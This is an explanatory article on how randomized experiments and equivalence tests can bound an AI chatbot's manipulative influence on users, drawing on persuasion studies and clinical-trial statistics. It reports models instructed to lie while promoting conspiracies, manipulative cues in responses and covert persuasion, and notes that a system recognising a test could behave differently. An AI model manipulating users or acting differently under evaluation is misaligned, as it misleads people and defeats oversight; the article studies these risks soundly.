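# Randomized experiments on people as evidence that an AI system does not manipulate

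## What a controlled experiment can offer when proof is not available

Randomized experiments on people measure how much an artificial intelligence (AI) system changes what its users believe, prefer and do. Researchers randomly assign some people to talk to the system and others to do something else, then compare the two groups, as in a drug trial. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has run dozens of studies of AI influence with more than 80,000 participants in two years, according to its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026).

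Most of this research is about whether AI can sway people, and by how much. A company about to release a chatbot instead wants to say that the chatbot does not manipulate its users, meaning, roughly, that it does not change their minds by deceiving them, frightening them or otherwise bypassing their judgement. A mathematical proof would best support that claim, but nobody can currently give one.

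### Why there is no proof

Engineers can state a property of software in mathematical form and prove that the program has it in every possible case, which testing cannot do. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that this method, called formal verification, has a long history in avionics and medical devices, but cautions that the guarantee is only as good as the model behind it.

According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a proof about an AI system needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks the system against the specification within the model. Better automated theorem proving would help with the verifier, but for manipulation the hard parts are the world model and the specification.

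Whether a message manipulates someone depends on what happens in that person's mind, so the world model would have to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues favour the proof-based approach, but they think it dubious to assume a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and open to inspection. Existing formal models are far cruder. Classical models of opinion change treat people as alike and boundedly rational, and *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) argues that they cannot capture coordinated AI influence. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that even physics, chemistry and biology lack anything like a complete set of symbolic rules. Psychology is surely further from having one. A sufficiently detailed model of people would also be a good tool for manipulating them, a danger that *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential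 Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raised.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest getting around this difficulty by having the model allow each person a set of possible reactions, then proving the system safe for every reaction in the set. That may be enough for a robot arm that must never hit a bystander, but it is less useful for conversation. A set wide enough to cover real people will include someone whom almost any sentence would mislead, and choosing a narrow set means assuming that people are hard to mislead.

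Writing the specification is no easier. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts outside the chat. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to extract its beliefs. In either version, "harm" has disputed borderline cases, as does "manipulate". Conversations are also open-ended, with each reply depending on the one before, so a specification cannot simply list the forbidden exchanges.

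Proofs about AI systems exist for properties that do not depend on meaning. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved that a software layer around an AI agent lets through only the actions that a stated policy permits, whatever the AI attempts. The proof does not depend on what the AI's words mean, so Moon and Varshney place truthfulness and non-deception outside its scope. Such a layer permits a manipulative message as it would any other message.

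### What random assignment measures

An experiment needs no model of people because it tests people directly. It gives an estimate with a known margin of error, though it does not cover every case.

When a user is asked a question, such as how strongly they support a certain policy, there are two potential outcomes: the answer they would give after talking with the chatbot, Y(1), and the answer they would give without talking with it, Y(0). The chatbot's effect on the user's answer is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe that difference, because the user either talks with the chatbot or does not.

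Comparing a user's answers before and after the conversation is a poor substitute for a controlled experiment. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) observe in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that people change even when nobody manipulates them. A chatbot may also talk someone out of a change of mind that was already under way, in which case the two answers match even though the chatbot had an effect.

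Researchers can estimate the average treatment effect, the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone in the study. Random assignment makes this possible. If a coin toss decides who gets the chatbot (the treatment group) and who gets the comparison (the control group), the groups differ only by chance in age, stubbornness, prior opinion or any other trait, measured or not. The control group's mean then estimates what the treatment group's mean would have been without the chatbot. The difference between the two means estimates the average effect, provided participants do not influence one another and the treatment does not cause some of them to drop out.

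Luck still blurs the estimate, and the standard error measures by how much. Suppose that 1,000 people take part, 500 in each group, and rate their support for the policy from 0 to 100. The treatment group averages 54 and the control group 51, so the estimated effect is 3 points. Suppose also that the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their mean, is 25 points in each group. Then

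standard error = √(25²/500 + 25²/500) ≈ 1.6 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from −0.1 to 6.1 points. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. This interval includes zero, so the effect would not be statistically significant by a conventional test, but the interval also includes an effect of 6 points. A developer who wants to show that the chatbot does little must therefore look at the upper end of the interval. Lowering that end takes many more participants, because halving the standard error requires four times as many.

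Studies of AI influence report effects in several units. To express the example in each, suppose that 55% of the treatment group and 50% of the control group end up above the midpoint of the scale.

| Unit | Calculation | Effect | Value if there is no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on the 0–100 scale | 54 − 51 | 3 | 0 |
| Standard deviations | 3 ÷ 25 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Percentage points | 55% − 50% | 5 | 0 |
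| Odds ratio | (55/45) ÷ (50/50) | 1.22 | 1 |

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a British study with more than 42,000 participants in which political conversations with AI moved attitudes by about 10 points on average. Simon compares this shift to that of a drinker who enters a bar mildly against beer and leaves lukewarm about it, still preferring wine.

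Effect sizes can't be converted from one unit to another at a fixed rate. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports effects of 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, which correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no policy question. The larger effect is about eleven times the smaller in standard deviations but about twenty times in percentage points. Odds ratios need the most care because their meaning depends on how many people in the control group take the action. An odds ratio of 1.22 means 5 extra people in a hundred if half the control group takes the action, but only about 2 in a thousand if 1% does.

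### Persuasion, manipulation and the difference between trying and succeeding

All these numbers measure how far people move, and none of them identifies what moved them. Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any influence through communication that changes what a person believes, prefers or does. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or subverting the person's reasoning. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, contrast it with rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. (Some writers, Simon among them, keep the word "persuasion" for the rational kind.)

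Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most proposals into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and gives counterexamples to all three. Nagging is neither hidden nor a trick, yet people commonly call it manipulative. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may add no new information, but they are not obviously manipulative. People can also manipulate by saying true things. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone who wants to keep you off a plane can mention recent crashes. Real conversations also mix manipulation with legitimate persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client's body.

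A change of opinion is not enough to show manipulation, because good reasons change minds too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on the risks of recent models, nonetheless takes a significant shift of opinion to indicate "successful persuasion and manipulation". Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than even champion debaters, and traced the advantage to how quickly it supplied large amounts of information. When the AI had to keep to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. This shows that a large effect can have an explanation other than trickery, but it does not rule out manipulation, since a large amount of information can still mislead through what it omits.

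In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), almost 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI model instructed to argue either for or against it and allowed to lie. The conversations shifted belief substantially in both directions. Participants' own impressions were not a reliable guide to whether they were being misled, since they rated the AI that promoted the conspiracy as more informative than the one that debunked it.

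Manipulation can also occur without any change of belief. Several definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describe it as an attempt, which may fail. Researchers therefore separate efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs or actions change after exposure to a system, from propensity, which is how often the system uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind's tests of one of its own models. Manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of responses when the model was told to use them and in 8.8% when it was only given a goal, but the extra cues often made no significant difference to participants' beliefs or actions.

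Belief change is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. Experiments are still useful for assurance because a small effect, unlike a large one, is informative under any definition of manipulation. If a chatbot barely changes people's beliefs on some question, any manipulation by the chatbot is probably not changing them much either. This inference can fail when honest information and manipulative pressure have opposite effects that cancel out in the average. A small effect also doesn't show how often the chatbot tries to manipulate people. A chatbot that constantly tries to frighten its users and fails would pass, although many philosophers hold that manipulation wrongs a person in itself. Someone has to examine the transcripts to detect such attempts.

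### What an assurance claim has to state

An experiment can support a statistical assurance, which is a claim made at a stated confidence level that a specific system's effect on a specific outcome in a specific population is below a stated bound. For example, an experiment might show with 95% confidence that, among British adults who use version 4.1 of a chatbot under its standard instructions for eight weeks, the average effect on support for a certain policy is below 2 points on a 0–100 scale, compared with using a search engine instead. The claim may not hold for a different system version, set of instructions, population, outcome, duration or comparison condition, and the same data may not support a tighter bound or a higher confidence level.

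Small changes to a model's version or instructions can greatly alter its behaviour. In the experiments of Costello and colleagues, one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies, and a prompt to provide only accurate information made persuasion towards them much weaker. A bound that holds under a developer's own instructions may not hold when a business licenses the model and writes its own instructions. The population studied also matters. Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India mostly responded differently from those in Britain and the United States.

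The choice of outcome can reverse the impression a study gives. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour*, had people make a donation decision after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. People judged the AI more convincing and trustworthy than the human, but donations did not differ across the groups. Hackenburg and colleagues tested an AI designed to raise money rather than advise, and found it nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at collecting real donations. The effect of duration is just as hard to predict. Kalla found a smaller effect from eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly whenever the topic arose than from a single openly persuasive conversation.

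The comparison condition deserves more attention than it gets. Carroll and colleagues ask what it would mean to have no recommender system, the software that selects what people see on a platform. The alternative could be a random selection, a chronological one, a competitor's system or no platform at all. In the Google DeepMind studies, the control group read cards that favoured one side. A result near zero in that comparison would mean that the chatbot sways people no more than slanted reading material does, which is a much weaker claim than that it does not sway them.

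The bound rests on a judgement about how much influence matters, and 2 points may be too many in a close election. Even in a sound experiment, a 95% upper bound falls below the true effect about one time in twenty, so a developer who tests twenty outcomes should expect about one bound to be wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that any empirical evaluation relies on test conditions resembling those of use. Their example is a self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention. Its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only until human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. Chatbot users may likewise become more trusting or more wary over time. And if a system can recognise a test and behave differently in it, recruiting more participants will not correct the result.

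## Showing that an effect is small with equivalence tests and upper bounds

A developer who seeks a statistical assurance has to show that any effect is small, and the ordinary significance test cannot do that.

### Why "not significant" is not enough

Suppose two companies each test a chatbot's effect on support for a policy, measured on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 points. One company assigns 100 people to each group and the other assigns 10,000. In both trials, the chatbot group averages 0.5 points higher than the control group.

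| | 100 per group | 10,000 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Standard error | 3.5 points | 0.35 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −6.4 to 7.4 | −0.2 to 1.2 |
| p-value | 0.89 | 0.16 |

The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the true effect is zero. By convention, only values below 0.05 count as significant, so both companies can truthfully report "no significant effect". But the small trial is compatible with an effect of 7 points, while the large one excludes anything much above 1. The p-values are misleading here because the small trial has the more reassuring p-value, even though it provides almost no information about the effect. With 40,000 people per group, the same estimate would be statistically significant, even though that trial would give the best evidence of the three that the effect is small.

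A company that wants a non-significant result can get one by running a small trial. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* (Fitzgerald, 2024) found that weak evidence of this kind is common even in the top five economics journals. Fitzgerald reanalysed the estimates behind 135 claims of no effect in 81 articles from these journals, and checked whether each estimate excluded effects above a lenient threshold, such as 0.2 standard deviations. Between 36% and 63% did not, depending on the measure of effect size. This was due more to imprecise estimates than to large effects.

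### Two one-sided tests

In an equivalence test, the researcher starts by assuming that the effect is at least as large as the smallest effect of interest, Δ, rather than zero, and needs data to reject that assumption. Nobody can show that an effect is exactly zero. Lakens points out in the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* that estimates would vary around zero even in a study of everyone in the world.

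The standard method comes from drug testing, where the statistician Donald Schuirmann formalised it in 1987 as the "two one-sided tests" procedure:

1. Before the trial, choose Δ. If Δ is 2 points, effects between −2 and 2 count as too small to matter.
2. Run the trial and compute the estimated effect D and its standard error SE.
3. Test against the upper limit by computing (D − Δ)/SE. A value below −1.645 rules out effects of Δ or more, with a 5% error rate.
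4. Test against the lower limit by computing (D + Δ)/SE. A value above 1.645 rules out effects of −Δ or less.
5. Claim equivalence only if both tests succeed.

A normally distributed quantity is more than 1.645 standard errors above its mean 5% of the time. Small trials need a slightly larger cutoff than 1.645. The trial with 10,000 people per group has results of −4.2 and 7.1, so it passes both tests. The trial with 100 per group has results of −0.4 and 0.7, so it fails both tests and is inconclusive.

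Running two tests here does not raise the chance of falsely claiming equivalence above 5%, although running more than one test usually raises the chance of a false result. The true effect can't be both above 2 and below −2. If it is above 2, a false claim of equivalence happens only if the upper test goes wrong, which it does at most 5% of the time. The same is true of the lower test if the effect is below −2.

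Both tests succeed exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval, from D − 1.645 × SE to D + 1.645 × SE, lies between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test uses one side, and a 90% interval leaves out 5% on each side.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) applies the procedure to a trial with 1,500 British adults. Every participant talked to a chatbot instructed to argue for a policy, and one group also saw a prominent label identifying it as an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had registered limits of ±3.7 points in advance. The label changed the chatbot's persuasive effect by an estimated 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. That implies a standard error of about 1.23, so the upper test gives (0.06 − 3.7)/1.23 ≈ −3.0, well below −1.645. The label therefore changed the effect by less than 3.7 points. An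 equivalence test bounds only the comparison that the researchers made, here label against no label, and the chatbot itself had a large effect, moving people without the label by 12.6 points.

A trial can also show that an effect is too large. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, recommend testing for this alongside the test for a small effect. If the whole 95% interval lies beyond Δ, the effect is large enough to matter. If the interval contains Δ, the trial usually can't establish whether the effect is small enough or too large.

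### The one-sided version for safety

Safety questions often concern one direction only. If the worry is that a shopping assistant makes people spend more, nobody needs a limit on how much less they spend. The developer can then drop the lower test and require only that

D + 1.645 × SE < Δ.

The left-hand side is the upper confidence bound. It is 6.3 points for the smaller invented trial and 1.1 points for the larger one, so only the larger trial supports a claim that the effect is below 2 points.

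Drug regulators call the one-sided version a non-inferiority comparison. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) includes a similar use, "non-inferior safety", which means showing that a drug does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount. The agency asks for 95% intervals, which changes the multiplier on the standard error from 1.645 to 1.96 and allows a 2.5% error rate.

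A one-sided test suits political opinions less well, because a push in either direction may be objectionable. A developer can test both directions, or define the outcome as movement towards whichever side the chatbot is suspected of favouring. The developer has to choose before seeing the data, since otherwise they could pick the direction that looks better.

### How many people a trial needs

The required sample size follows from the pass rule. Let δ be the bound in standard deviations, so that 2 points on the example scale is δ = 2/25 = 0.08. With n people in each group, or arm, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n) standard deviations. If d is the estimated effect in the same unit, the trial passes when

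d < δ − z_α√(2/n),

where z_α is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. Suppose the true effect is zero. The estimate d then varies around zero with standard error √(2/n). For a harmless chatbot to pass 90% of the time (the trial's power), the threshold on the right must lie 1.282 standard errors above zero, because a normally distributed quantity stays below that point 90% of the time. Writing z_β for 1.282,

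δ − z_α√(2/n) = z_β√(2/n).

Solving for n gives

n = 2(z_α + z_β)²/δ².

The numerator is 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² ≈ 17.1. For a bound of 0.5 standard deviations, the formula gives 69 people per arm, and Lakens's software example gives 70.

If the chatbot has a small true effect μ, also in standard deviations, δ − μ replaces δ in the formula because the true effect is closer to the bound. When μ is half of δ, the required sample is four times as large as when μ is zero.

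| Bound δ | Points on the example scale | People per arm if the true effect is zero | If it is a quarter of the bound | If it is half the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 430 | 760 | 1,710 |
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 6,850 | 12,200 | 27,400 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 42,800 | 76,100 | 171,300 |

Planning for a true effect of zero gives the cheapest trial, but Lakens warns that it leads to inconclusive results when the true effect is small but positive. The smaller of the two effects that Kalla reported was 0.034 standard deviations. If a chatbot's true effect were that size, a trial would need about 67,000 people per arm to support a bound of 0.05, and no sample size could properly support a bound of 0.02 because the true effect would exceed it.

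The easiest way to reduce the number of participants needed is to ask for their opinions both before and after the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr assumed in their planning that the earlier answer would explain 45% of the variation in the later one. Adjusting for it then cuts the required sample by 45%, from 6,850 to about 3,800 per arm for a bound of 0.05. With about 500 people per arm and limits of 0.15 standard deviations, they calculated an 89.4% chance of passing the equivalence test if the label had no effect. Using the European regulator's 2.5% error rate increases the required sample by 23%, and assigning whole groups instead of individuals increases it further, because members of a group resemble one another.

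### Who decides what is too small to matter

The sample size and the meaning of the result both depend on the smallest effect of interest, yet no formula gives it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, a 2026 experiment, used 0.15 standard deviations, a quarter of the chatbot's persuasive effect in a pilot study, and states that there was "no scientific justification for this number". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's limits also correspond to 0.15. That may be reasonable for judging whether a label weakens a very persuasive chatbot. It would be lax as a limit on how far an ordinary assistant may move its users, since 3.7 points is almost 30% of what their chatbot achieved when it was trying to persuade.

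A developer could instead compare the chatbot with political advertising, which most democracies permit. The bound would be the average effect of an advertisement on the same outcome. This comparison is easy to understand, but viewers know that an advertisement is meant to persuade them and they also hear from the other side, whereas a popular chatbot could push millions of people in the same direction without their noticing. An effect measured in past campaigns also may not hold for new participants, a new question or a new election. The European Medicines Agency has the same concern about drugs, and considers a three-arm trial, with the new drug, an established drug and a placebo, the best design scientifically. A chatbot trial could similarly show the advertisement to a third group. Even then, someone would have to argue that it is acceptable for an assistant to have as much influence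 as an advertisement.

Fitzgerald recommends surveying people who have no stake in the result. Before the trial, researchers ask experts or those affected for the smallest effect they would consider meaningful in practice, and use the median answer as the threshold. For the economics study, Fitzgerald asked 62 researchers what share of failed equivalence tests they would tolerate, and the median answer was between 11% and 13%. For a chatbot, election officials, advertisers and users may well give different answers, so a developer would have to publish the list of respondents along with the median.

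Psychologists sometimes estimate the threshold for a noticeable change by asking participants whether they feel different. In a study that Lakens describes, when people said their mood had changed "a little" over several days, their scores had changed by about 0.3 points on a 1–5 scale. This method works poorly for manipulation, because people may not notice hidden influence.

Limiting the total number of people affected can require a much stricter bound. On a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly, one percentage point is 0.02 standard deviations, an effect that many psychologists would ignore. But if a chatbot with 300 million users raises the share answering yes by one point, 3 million more people answer yes. A regulator who wanted to keep that number below 100,000 would need a bound of 0.033 percentage points, or 0.00067 standard deviations, and the formula then requires about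 38 million people per arm.

No recruited panel is that large. In drug trials, the European Medicines Agency rejects picking a bound that the budget can reach and calling it the smallest effect of interest. When a feasible trial cannot exclude a difference that matters, the agency says, the sponsor should admit it rather than define "an arbitrary achievable margin". Evaluators of chatbots with very large audiences may often have to admit the same. The multiplication is also limited because it treats a slight shift in everyone like a large shift in a few people, and an average cannot reveal rare, severe harm.

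### Bounds chosen to pass

A sceptic can rightly object that a developer who sets the bound after seeing the results will set it where the chatbot passes. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2018) gives the extreme case, in which a researcher whose 90% interval runs from −0.2 to 0.5 declares limits of ±0.51 and passes. Anyone who always sets the limits just outside the interval will pass whatever the true effect is.

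The 2026 paper *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* reports an experiment on whether people cooperate less with partners labelled as AI. It discloses that its equivalence test, with limits of ±5 tokens, was not in the preregistration. The confidence interval ruled out effects above about 4 tokens. The limits may be sensible, but a reader can't tell whether the researchers would have chosen them if the interval had been wider.

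Preregistration, which means publishing the plan before collecting data, prevents this, but as Fitzgerald notes, a developer can still register a very generous bound. Campbell and Gustafson give the example of ximelagatran, a blood thinner meant to replace warfarin. Two large trials met their preset criterion, that the rate of strokes and similar events be no more than 2 percentage points higher than with warfarin. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judged that margin too generous, and the agency refused approval, partly for that reason and partly because of concerns about liver damage.

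The FDA has also accepted a margin that nobody registered. The maker of Afrezza, an inhaled insulin, had not set a non-inferiority margin for one of its trials, so the FDA's statistician applied the standard margin for insulins, 0.4 percentage points of a blood-sugar measure. The upper bound on the difference was 0.3 points, and the FDA accepted the claim. The sponsor could not have tailored that margin to its results. Campbell and Gustafson conclude that the margin has to be independent of the data, which a date stamp helps to establish and an outside standard establishes better. Chatbots have no standard margin yet, so an assurance is more credible if someone other than the developer sets the margin before the trial.

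Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, propose reporting the upper bound itself instead of using a pass mark, for example "with 95% confidence, the effect is below 1.1 points". Readers can then apply their own thresholds, so a regulator who tolerates an effect of 2 points could accept this result, while a campaigner who tolerates only 1 point could not. Some research on AI models already reports such bounds. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls them "exclusion bounds" to distinguish them from a finding of equivalence, and cautions that they do not limit how much small effects can build up over repeated use.

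Critics reply that the method can never fail, since every trial yields some bound. They add that an identical second trial would have only an even chance of producing a bound as low as the first. Koobs and Koning answer that the bound should be judged by whether it helps people make decisions, and that it holds in 95% of trials no matter how hard the threshold is to justify. This guarantee requires fixing the confidence level in advance. It no longer applies if a developer looks at the bounds for 90%, 95% and 99% and publishes the most convenient one, although Koobs and Koning also offer wider bounds that remain valid in that case.

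The proposal suits chatbots well because nobody agrees on the threshold, but readers still have to judge whether the upper bound is low enough. If a company truthfully reports an effect "below 6.3 points", readers have to recognise that this is a weak claim. That would be easier if the company published the upper bound next to a threshold that outsiders chose in advance.

### Claims about every topic

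A chatbot's average effect over many topics can be small even if it is very persuasive on one of them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr spread their 1,500 participants over 60 policy issues, which leaves about eight people per arm on each issue. Their limit of 3.7 points therefore applies to the average over those issues and is almost no evidence about the effect on any single one.

A developer who claims that the effect is below the bound on every topic is claiming that it is below the bound even on the topic with the largest effect. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on any of 20 topics, each tested on separate people. With a bound of 0.2 standard deviations and 430 people per arm, each topic has a 90% chance of passing. The chance that all 20 pass is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

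If the developer commits to a single verdict, that all 20 topics must pass, the error rate needs no correction for multiple tests, for the same reason as with the two one-sided tests. If the effect on even one topic exceeds the bound, the verdict can be falsely reassuring only if that topic passes by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. The highest of the 20 upper bounds is likewise a valid 95% bound on the worst effect among the topics tested. It will be pessimistic, because the highest of 20 noisy figures usually comes from a topic where chance raised the estimate. In the example, it would average about 0.24 standard deviations for a harmless chatbot. Restoring a 90% chance that every topic passes takes about 890 people per arm on each topic.

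The developer does need to correct the bounds if it publishes one for each topic and wants readers to rely on all of them, or if it highlights the topics that passed. With 20 separate 95% bounds, the chance that at least one lies below the true effect is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error rate by the number of bounds. Each bound then has an error rate of 0.25% instead of 5%, and the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 2.81. With this correction, a 90% chance that all the bounds fall below 0.2 requires about 1,450 people per arm on each topic, or 58,000 in total, compared with 860 for a trial of a single average effect.

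The number of combinations grows further when a study also varies the chatbot's instructions and measures several outcomes. Twenty topics, ten sets of instructions and five outcomes make 1,000 combinations. The multiplier on the standard error grows slowly, to 3.9, but each of the 200 combinations of topic and instructions needs its own participants. Even a strict correction covers only the combinations tested. A developer could bound the average effect over actual use by drawing topics at random from real conversations, but the sample might miss the worst topic.

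### Looking at the data more than once

Checking results as they arrive creates a similar problem, because each look is another chance to pass by luck. If a developer computes the upper bound at five equally spaced points during a trial and stops as soon as it falls below Δ, the chance of a false assurance when the true effect equals Δ rises from 5% to about 13%.

Isager and Fitzgerald imagine a company that tests a sales tactic and keeps collecting data until the result is conclusive. The error rates Isager and Fitzgerald describe no longer hold in this case unless the company adjusts its tests for the repeated looks at the data. A simple adjustment is to fix the number of looks in advance and divide the 5% error rate among them, so that each of five looks uses 1%. More efficient schemes exist, and Koobs and Koning extend their bounds to trials that can stop at any time. The European Medicines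 Agency warns that changing the planned sample size partway through an equivalence trial can substantially inflate the error rate, even if the person making the change does not know who received which treatment.

### How poor measurement hides an effect

Careless work can help researchers get the result they hope for in an equivalence trial, whereas in an ordinary trial it makes the effect they hope for harder to find. The European Medicines Agency calls a trial's ability to detect real differences its "assay sensitivity" and warns that two treatments look more alike than they are when a trial lacks it.

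Inattentive participants can make a chatbot pass an equivalence test it should fail. Suppose a chatbot moves people who pay attention by 2.4 points, and the largest acceptable effect is 2 points. If a quarter of participants click through the conversation without reading it, the average effect falls to 0.75 × 2.4 = 1.8 points. The chatbot will then pass a large enough trial, and adding participants makes this wrong result more likely. The measured effect also shrinks if people in the treatment group hardly use the chatbot, or if people in the control group use a similar one at home.

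Random noise in the answers doesn't change the average difference in points, but it widens the confidence interval, which makes it harder for the developer to show that the effect is small. It also increases the standard deviation, so the same effect is smaller when measured in standard deviations. If a careful questionnaire has a standard deviation of 20 points and a crude one has 30, an effect of 3 points is 0.15 standard deviations on the first and 0.10 on the second. The effect would therefore exceed a bound of 0.12 only on the careful questionnaire. Lakens recommends stating bounds in the original units, which removes this loophole.

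Researchers can screen out inattentive people if they do it before random assignment. Removing them afterwards may take different kinds of people out of each group. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants to write a few sentences about what they would change in the world. They turned away 56 people whose answers were incoherent and 53 who failed two attention checks before assigning the rest to groups. They later asked participants whether they remembered the label, and 97.8% of those who had seen it did.

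A trial is even more convincing if it includes a treatment that should have an effect. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions to persuade them, and the persuasive effect in this group fell by about half, to 6.3 points. The trial could therefore detect a drop of that size, which makes its near-zero result for the label alone much more believable. A developer testing an ordinary assistant could add a group that talks to the same model instructed to persuade. If that group's opinions do not change either, the ordinary assistant's small effect may only mean that the experiment could not detect persuasion.

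## Rare harm and the share of people harmed

Suppose a chatbot moves one user in a thousand by 50 points on the 0–100 scale and has no effect on anyone else. Its average effect is 0.05 points, so a large enough trial would show that the average is far below a bound of 2 points. But if the chatbot had a billion users, it would drastically change the minds of a million people. To rule out harm of this kind, a developer has to count the people affected.

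### What it means to find no cases

Let the harm be something that either happens to a participant or does not, such as stopping a prescribed medicine on the chatbot's advice. If each person's risk is p, and participants do not affect one another, the probability that none of n participants comes to harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the risk is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

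(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The data were still compatible with a risk as high as 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

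If a chatbot trial with 10,000 participants finds no cases of harm, the 95% upper bound on the share of people harmed is about 3 in 10,000. Among a billion users, that rate would mean 300,000 cases. Lowering the bound to 1,000 cases per billion users would take a trial of 3 million participants with no cases. A single case among the 10,000 participants would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000.

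Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much testers can conclude when they send a model adversarial prompts and get no harmful replies. The table shows the probability that a model with a given harm rate would give no harmful replies to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used test set. The last column gives the number of prompts that would reduce that probability to 5%.

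| True harm rate | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |

Kaur concludes that tests using sets of prompts are good evidence about common harms and very poor evidence about rare ones. The same arithmetic applies to experiments on people if each participant counts once, since a hundred conversations with one person are not a hundred independent trials. Kaur makes a similar point about prompts written from a common template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, a test set provides only as much information as a set of independent prompts less than a third of its size.

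In trials on people, some participants will stop taking their medicine even without a chatbot, so the control group can have cases too. The developer then has to compare two rates, which takes many more participants. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% requires 3,679 prompts per arm. The same formula gives about 37,000 per arm if both rates are ten times lower.

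### The same limit in aircraft software

Engineers ran into this problem when computers took over the controls of aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Seeing one failure would take more than a million years of testing with a single copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

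*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar result by a different argument. If software has run for some period without failing, and nothing else is known about it, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next period of the same length. A developer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure therefore has to test the software for a billion failure-free hours first. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, so developers have to establish confidence in the software again after every change, which for a chatbot would mean after every new version.

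A good record with earlier products adds only limited confidence in the next one. With no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next product will meet the standard at (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes in a row. After eight harmless models, the ninth would have a 90% chance of being harmless, provided it resembles the others.

Starting with a stronger belief can give a smaller upper bound from the same data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) returns to an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, in which 167 patients receive a new contrast agent (a substance that makes organs easier to see in a scan) and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. An analyst who expected the new agent to be about as safe as the old one would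 arrive at 0.11%. Winkler and colleagues think it better to use such knowledge openly than to report only a cautious bound. Their analyst could rely on long experience with the old agent, but nobody has a comparable record for manipulation by chatbots, so a low bound would mostly reflect the developer's optimism.

### How many people did the chatbot harm?

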